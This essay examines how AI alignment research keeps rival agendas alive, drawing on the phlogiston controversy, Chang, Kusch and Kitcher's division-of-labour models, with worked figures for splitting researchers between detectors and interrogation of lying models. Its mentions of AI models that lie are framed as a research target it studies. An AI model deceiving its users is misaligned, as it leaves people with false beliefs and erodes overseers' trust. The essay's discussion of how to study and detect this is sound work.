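An organiser of a theory conference that Wentworth had praised disagreed with his verdict on everyone else. The organiser defended work on sparse autoencoders and debate, and thought frightening demonstrations of AI misbehaviour probably influence policy more than a long theoretical essay. Theory might also arrive too late or fail, in which case the mainstream work would be what mattered. Another researcher said people who disagree with the mainstream should demonstrate a better approach on real systems, partly to avoid fooling themselves with beautiful ideas.

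In a more sympathetic reply, one person accepted that the mainstream work is useful, but argued that one more researcher would now add more to theory because so few people do it. They also worried that theory would find it ever harder to attract talent and money as the rest of the field grew. This argument is stronger than Wentworth's because it doesn't require most alignment research to be worthless, though theory must still have a reasonable chance of success, which MIRI's leaders had come to doubt.

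Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks a different favourite, mechanistic interpretability, dominated safety research for years despite poor results. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, which nobody should expect to understand by tracing every small part. They preferred to study larger patterns of activity inside a model, an approach Hendrycks had helped to develop. Their evidence included DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

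Hendrycks's case is easier to assess than Wentworth's because researchers have tested some of the methods he criticises. He is right that researchers put a great deal of effort into sparse autoencoders before comparing them properly with simple alternatives. But they would hardly have published those comparisons if the field had closed the question. Some of the method's leading developers helped run the comparisons, and they changed direction within a year or so of their main effort.

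The critics also disagree about what the field does too much of. Wentworth wants more people on deep theory and fewer on tractable experiments. Hendrycks wants fewer people tracing mechanisms. DeepMind's team and Ngo disagreed about whether the field does too much basic science or too little. They could all be partly right, but if the field had settled on one approach, their complaints would probably be more similar.

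Rough counts of researchers support the same conclusion. In McAleese's 2025 figures, interpretability is among the largest areas of technical safety research, but far from the whole of it. These counts depend on how one draws the categories, and they combine people who take opposing approaches. Someone repairing sparse autoencoders and someone who thinks neurons are readable without them would both count under interpretability.

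So alignment researchers as a whole favour some agendas without having reached a consensus. The danger of agreeing too early is greater for particular agendas. Debate is still attracting new work, but agent foundations has lost its main institution, and natural abstraction depends heavily on Wentworth. Ambitious interpretability still has defenders, but DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams turned away from it within about a year of each other. Each team gave its own sensible reasons, just as each researcher in Zollman's example had sensible reasons for going back to the old treatment.

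Counting agendas may also miss assumptions they share. Researchers who build detectors, repair autoencoders or test debate disagree about methods, but most assume that experiments on current models reveal something useful about much more capable ones. If that assumption is wrong, a field with fifty experimental agendas could be as badly misled as a field with one.

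## How rival approaches are kept alive or lost

An agenda can disappear simply because its last few researchers each move to work they prefer. Pluralism is meant to prevent this by deliberately keeping several rival approaches to the same problem alive. Hasok Chang, who thinks chemists dropped phlogiston too early, wants scientists to cultivate rival systems in every field, even where one theory seems to have won.

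### Chang's two arguments

Kusch divides the benefits Chang claims for pluralism into those of toleration and those of interaction. A field that tolerates several systems is insured against the failure of any one of them. It can also use each where it works best, as physicists do with classical and quantum mechanics. When the systems interact, their supporters compete, borrow one another's results and sometimes combine them.

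Chang's best example of interaction is Nicholson and Carlisle's puzzle of why a current through water releases hydrogen and oxygen at different wires. Chemists worked with several unsatisfactory explanations for most of the nineteenth century. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius explained the effect by ions, charged particles already present in the liquid. Chang argues that Arrhenius drew on three rival systems. Jöns Jacob Berzelius proposed charged particles, Michael Faraday rejected the idea that the wires simply pull the particles apart, and Rudolf Clausius proposed that molecules split up by themselves as they move about. Chang thinks Arrhenius could not have reached his theory by the same path if one system had driven out the others.

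Adam Shimi retells this history in "Levels of Pluralism", an essay he wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture. It opens with the question "When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?" He also gives examples of fields that did well without rival approaches. Physicists got a great deal out of Newton's mechanics alone, and linguists reconstructed much of the lost ancestor of most European languages with a single method.

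Shimi distinguishes four kinds of variety in research. One researcher can use several methods, and a field can support several approaches to one version of a problem, several versions of the problem, or several different problems. For example, detectors and interrogation are two approaches to the problem of lying models. Whether a model says what it believes and whether it leaves its user with a false belief are two versions of that problem. Shimi expects the most benefit from variety in approaches and versions. He distrusts variety in problems because researchers will drift towards the easy ones, which is dangerous when a field has to solve a particular one.

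### The campaign against phlogiston

Lavoisier's side had the better case by 1791, but it won through open attacks as well as experiments. In 1785, once he had his theory of water, Lavoisier openly attacked phlogiston. Blumenthal quotes him calling it "imaginary" and more of a hindrance to chemistry than a help.

In 1787 Lavoisier, Guyton, Berthollet and Fourcroy published a new system of chemical names. Dephlogisticated air became oxygen, and a calx became an oxide, so anyone who used the new names described an experiment in Lavoisier's terms before arguing about what it meant. The German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg thought chemists did not yet know enough to reach a verdict, and he resented the attempt to dictate their language.

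Kirwan published his defence of phlogiston the same year. Within a year Marie-Anne Lavoisier had translated it into French, and her husband and his allies had written a reply to each chapter. In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier published his textbook, and his group started its own journal, the *Annales de chimie*. Jean-Claude Delamétherie, who followed Priestley, edited the established *Journal de physique*, so both sides now had a journal in Paris.

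The campaign looks less sinister when examined in detail. Kusch cites a historian who found the exchange with Kirwan respectful on all sides, and another who pointed out that Priestley had built an international network of supporters of his own. The French edition of Kirwan's essay also helped pluralism, because it gave readers the rival theory at length alongside the objections.

Chang doubts that the campaign explains most conversions. Experienced chemists could see what the new names were for, and those with other reasons to resist did. He thinks the names mainly strengthened the habits of people who had already converted and helped train students who knew nothing else. Training students matters for an agenda's survival because an agenda that recruits none ends when its members retire.

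Klein adds that Lavoisier's system served goals that chemists on both sides shared, including making chemistry easier to teach and discuss. She thinks phlogiston's defenders could have competed if they had agreed on their own set of names, but they would first have had to agree on what phlogiston was.

### How fast chemists converted

Kusch uses the historian Carleton Perrin's counts for France. By 1789, 45 authors had accepted the central parts of Lavoisier's system, and another 24 announced their support in the 1790s. Six, or 8% of the total, kept resisting after 1789. Other countries followed later. In Sweden, nobody published a defence of the new system until 1795.

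In Germany the dispute came down to whether chemists could trust Lavoisier's report that red mercury calx gives off oxygen when heated. In 1790 and 1791 several defenders of phlogiston said that fresh calx gave none, and that his must have absorbed water from the air. Chemists in Berlin repeated the experiment and got oxygen every time. The defenders then conceded that oxygen appeared, but said it came from water, and they took any oxygen a chemist found as proof that he had not dried the calx properly.

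Sociologists call this kind of deadlock the experimenters' regress. The two sides could not agree on the result until they agreed on who had done the experiment well, and they judged that by the result. Sigismund Hermbstädt, a Berlin supporter of Lavoisier, broke the deadlock in 1793. He took calx that his opponents had sent him, heated it in front of more than a dozen witnesses, including their students, and published the results in a widely read periodical. Resistance faltered within months. By 1796 most German chemists had converted or stopped arguing, and their colleagues had virtually ostracised the few who had not.

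That year, Priestley wrote that few scientific revolutions had been "so great, so sudden, and so general". He knew of almost nobody who still supported phlogiston, apart from James Watt and other old friends in Birmingham.

Chang thinks this picture of a clean victory is wrong. He lists 24 dissenters: eleven who held on to phlogiston, eight who compromised or stayed neutral, and five mostly younger critics of Lavoisier, such as Davy. Kusch objects to many of the names. Three of the 24 had died by 1786. Chang counts Berthollet and Gadolin among the undecided, but Berthollet was one of Lavoisier's closest allies, and Gadolin published the first Swedish textbook of Lavoisier's chemistry in 1798.

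Very few people were still developing phlogiston theory by the late 1790s, and Priestley's gloomy account was roughly accurate about this. Chang is right that many chemists accepted only parts of Lavoisier's system, but a chemist who believed in oxygen and doubted caloric did nothing to develop phlogiston theory.

### Kusch's and Gordin's objections

Kusch's main objection is that Chang counts only experiments and theoretical arguments as reasons. Most chemists could not repeat the important experiments, so they had to decide whom to believe, and they had sensible ways to decide, such as checking who had been reliable before. Kusch argues that these further reasons made it rational to side with Lavoisier, even if the experiments alone left the question open.

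Franklin Jacoby thinks there were also ordinary good reasons. In *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism*, he points out that chemists on both sides already trusted the balance, so it was hard to keep doubting results Lavoisier obtained by weighing.

Chang replied in 2015 that Lavoisier's victory was slow and incomplete, and denied that chemists had overwhelming reasons to trust Lavoisier and his allies. He also said his case for pluralism does not depend on the history of phlogiston.

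Kusch's argument is a good one about which theory to accept, since a provincial apothecary in 1795 would have been foolish to disagree with nearly every leading chemist in Europe. But the argument does not establish whether three or four of those chemists should have kept pursuing phlogiston, which they could have done while believing in oxygen.

The historian Michael Gordin (2014), in *The Tory Interpretation of History*, objects to Chang's claim that phlogiston would have led to the electron sooner. He argues that we can count this as a gain only because of the physics that developed without phlogiston. In his view, Chang also overlooks what might have been lost, since chemists working on phlogiston would have had less time for other things. Perhaps the idea of entropy would have come later, or nobody would have learned to identify elements by the light they give off. Gordin also finds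 Chang surprisingly casual about which fringe theories a pluralist may refuse to support.

The point about hindsight doesn't refute the insurance argument, since people can insure themselves without knowing what will go wrong. But Gordin is right that insurance takes resources. To judge whether it is worth having, we need to know how many people it requires and what they would otherwise have achieved.

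### Dividing a hundred researchers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist followed the evidence exactly, all of them would change sides as soon as they heard the result. Each would be acting rationally, but anyone in charge of the whole community would want some of them to keep working on phlogiston.

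Kitcher's real example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to rule out Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, because it required impossibly large forces. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory, and in the 1960s geologists came to accept that the continents move. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from the persistence of du Toit and the others, even if it was unreasonable.

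His model gives each method a "return function", the chance that it succeeds if n people work on it. Suppose 100 researchers want to catch lying models, and the chances are

- detectors: 0.6n/(n + 10)
- interrogation: 0.3n/(n + 10).

Detectors are twice as likely to succeed as the other method when the same number of people work on each. Each method's chance of success rises quickly with the first few people and then levels off, at 60% for detectors and 30% for the other method. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are their separate chances.

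| On detectors | On interrogation | Detectors work | Interrogation works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 54.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| 95 | 5 | 54.3% | 10.0% | 58.9% |
| 90 | 10 | 54.0% | 15.0% | 60.9% |
| 70 | 30 | 52.5% | 22.5% | 63.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 62.5% |

Putting everyone on detectors, the better method, gives about a 55% chance of success, while a 70/30 split between detectors and interrogation gives about 63%. The last thirty people on detectors add only two percentage points to that method's chance, but the same thirty give interrogation a 22.5% chance of its own. Putting just ten people on interrogation provides about three-quarters of the gain from the split, and five provide half.

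The benefit of dividing the work depends on having plenty of people. With ten researchers instead of a hundred, putting them all on detectors gives a 30% chance, and no split raises that by even half a percentage point. Kitcher derives the more general result that dividing the work helps when the field is large, when extra people quickly improve a method's chances, and when the rival methods don't differ too much in promise.

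### When both methods fail together

The table treats failures of detectors and interrogation as independent, but both methods might depend on future models lying in roughly the way present ones do. If future models lie differently, both methods could fail together.

Let s be the chance that this shared assumption is true, and keep the overall chances for the 70/30 split at 52.5% and 22.5%. The methods can succeed only when the assumption holds, so in that case their chances are 0.525/s and 0.225/s. If they are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one works is

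s × [1 − (1 − 0.525/s)(1 − 0.225/s)].

The split gives the 63% in the table when s is 100%, about 60% when s is 80%, and about 55% when s is 60%. Its gain over putting everyone on detectors therefore falls from nearly nine points to less than one. If interrogation worked only in cases where detectors also worked, the split would be slightly worse than putting everyone on detectors.

A funder who wants insurance should therefore ask how each agenda would fail. Within interpretability, Gao's pursuit of complete understanding at OpenAI could be useful if partial understanding turns out to be too unreliable, and the DeepMind team's pragmatic work could be useful if complete understanding turns out to be impossible. But both would suffer if lessons from today's networks did not apply to later systems. Agent foundations is less exposed to that risk, so a few people there may add more insurance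 than the same number working on another kind of detector, even if its chance of success is lower.

### Credit for being first

Some researchers have to work on the less promising method. Kitcher showed that selfish researchers may divide themselves between methods better than high-minded ones who all choose the method with the best prospects.

Suppose that if a method works, one of its researchers, chosen at random, becomes famous. With n people on detectors, each has a 0.6/(n + 10) chance of fame. If all 100 people work on detectors, each has about a 0.5% chance, while the first person to switch to interrogation would have a 2.7% chance. People should keep switching until the chances are equal, at 0.75% each, with 70 on detectors and 30 on interrogation. In this example, researchers seeking fame end up very close to the best split, which is 67 and 33.

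Researchers who only want to reduce risk can also keep a rival approach alive if they ask where they would add the most. The first person to move from detectors to interrogation raises the field's overall chance of success from 54.5% to 55.7%. The rival approach can be lost if everyone instead asks which method is best and works on that one.

Michael Strevens used a similar model to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he treats any reward scheme as a way of distributing effort among research programmes. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society. If it also earns no credit, researchers have no reason to join a programme that will probably come second, unless so few people are working on it that the risk is worth taking.

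These models assume that each researcher knows how many people work on every approach and how likely each approach is to succeed. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes the models' behaviour qualitatively. Weisberg's research summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, concludes that the models do not support such confidence in the priority rule. In alignment, two people can easily disagree by a factor of ten about an agenda's chances of success.

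*Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) argues that giving credit for being first also discourages people from checking results. If nobody repeats the experiment that made an agenda look hopeless, the field may abandon the agenda because of an error in that experiment. And alignment may have no recognisable moment of discovery to reward, since nobody can yet test a method on the systems it is meant for.

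### Practical ways to keep an agenda going

Incentives may not produce a good division of researchers among rival approaches, so funders and institutions may have to arrange one deliberately. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, makes this point about science in general, and stresses training and recruitment because it is difficult to move scientists from one method to another.

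The most direct way to keep rival agendas alive is for a funder to reserve money for them. It could set aside a tenth of its budget for agendas that most of its advisers would not choose, which in the example provides most of the available insurance. In 2022 Shimi ran Refine, an incubator at Conjecture that paid people for about three months to develop unusual ideas about alignment. Such a programme can add new rivals, but three months' pay is not enough to sustain an existing one.

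Spreading an agenda across separate institutions protects it when one leader changes their mind. Gao's work at OpenAI did not depend on the DeepMind team's decision to give up on complete understanding. Agent foundations was more vulnerable because so much of it was at MIRI. But institutions that share a funder can still lose their money at the same time.

Publishing negative results takes far fewer resources than either, and it helps people who may never have heard of the agenda's founders. The French edition of Kirwan's essay is a good model. The people leaving an agenda could publish the best case for it, and its defenders and critics could add comments chapter by chapter. Someone who wanted to revive the agenda ten years later would then know which objections to answer first.

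Tools and archives need more upkeep than papers do. The tell group's stored software and recorded lies may be useless in five years unless someone also keeps a working copy of the models they came from. AI could make this upkeep much easier by updating old code and rerunning old experiments on new models.

According to Gordin, Chang had successive classes of students study the history of chlorine. Each class inherited the notes, materials and drafts of the classes before it, and the project eventually produced a book. A university course could keep a stalled alignment agenda going in the same way, with each year's students repeating one old experiment and trying one new one.

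Such courses would also preserve skills that nobody has written down. Gordin mentions an argument by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that the world could partly lose the ability to design nuclear weapons if designers stopped passing on their unwritten knowledge. Alignment researchers could lose the skill of finding a faint signal in a network's activity in the same way. If researchers can protect an agenda in only one way besides keeping a written record, training one or two younger people is probably the best choice.

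### The case against

Every person who keeps an old agenda alive is unavailable for something else, and small teams may achieve nothing. The example was generous to them, because its return functions rise fastest for the first few people. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. Suppose a method reaches its full potential with 20 people, and with fewer it has a fraction 3x² − 2x³ of that potential, where x is the number of people divided by 20. Interrogation, with its ceiling of 30%, would then have these chances:

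| People | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 30% |

One stubborn researcher can now achieve almost nothing alone, and the pursuit of fame no longer draws people to the rival approach. If all 100 people work on detectors, each has a 0.6% chance of fame. Anyone who left alone would have a 0.2% chance, so nobody leaves, even though detectors also need only 20 people and the other 80 add nothing. If five people left together, each would have a 0.9% chance. Kitcher concludes that a field can benefit from "a certain amount of local autocracy", meaning laboratory heads who can move a whole group at once.

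If the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety were spread evenly over 60 agendas, each agenda would have ten people, and many of those teams could be too small to succeed. Staffing fifteen agendas properly and keeping written records of the other forty-five may protect the field better against failed agendas.

Protection can also keep failed work going. A group with guaranteed funding has less reason to run a test it might fail, and its members can come to treat the group's survival as a sign of success. A funder can guard against this by asking the group to name, each year, the next experiment it would run and a result that would count against its core claim. Priestley could have named both at the time of his lead experiment, but he could hardly have done so when he was explaining away missing acid.

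The time needed to restart an agenda also limits its value as a backup. One that would take four years to restart is of little use to someone who expects dangerous AI in three.

### How small a group can be

A group that only has to keep an agenda recoverable can be much smaller than one that has to make progress. The smaller group needs to preserve the data, keep the main experiment working, notice when a new tool or result changes the agenda's prospects, and teach newcomers.

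Suppose each member of a research group has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and nobody replaces those who leave. The chance that everyone leaves within five years is about 30% for a group of three, 14% for five and 2% for ten. If the remaining members always train a replacement within the year, a group of three dies out only if all three leave in the same year. The chance of that happening within five years is about 4%, which is lower than the chance for a group of five that trains no replacements.

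These figures are based on the assumption that people leave for unrelated reasons. If one grant pays all three, they could all leave when it ends, so it would be safer to have them at two institutions with different funders. They don't need to work on the agenda full-time. Three people each working on it one day a week would cost the field less than one full-time salary.

A group can check whether three is enough for its agenda by asking a newcomer, once a year, to reproduce the main result from the archive with a few hours of help. If she succeeds, the agenda could probably survive the loss of any one member. If she fails, the group should find out what information was missing from the archive and add it while someone still remembers it.
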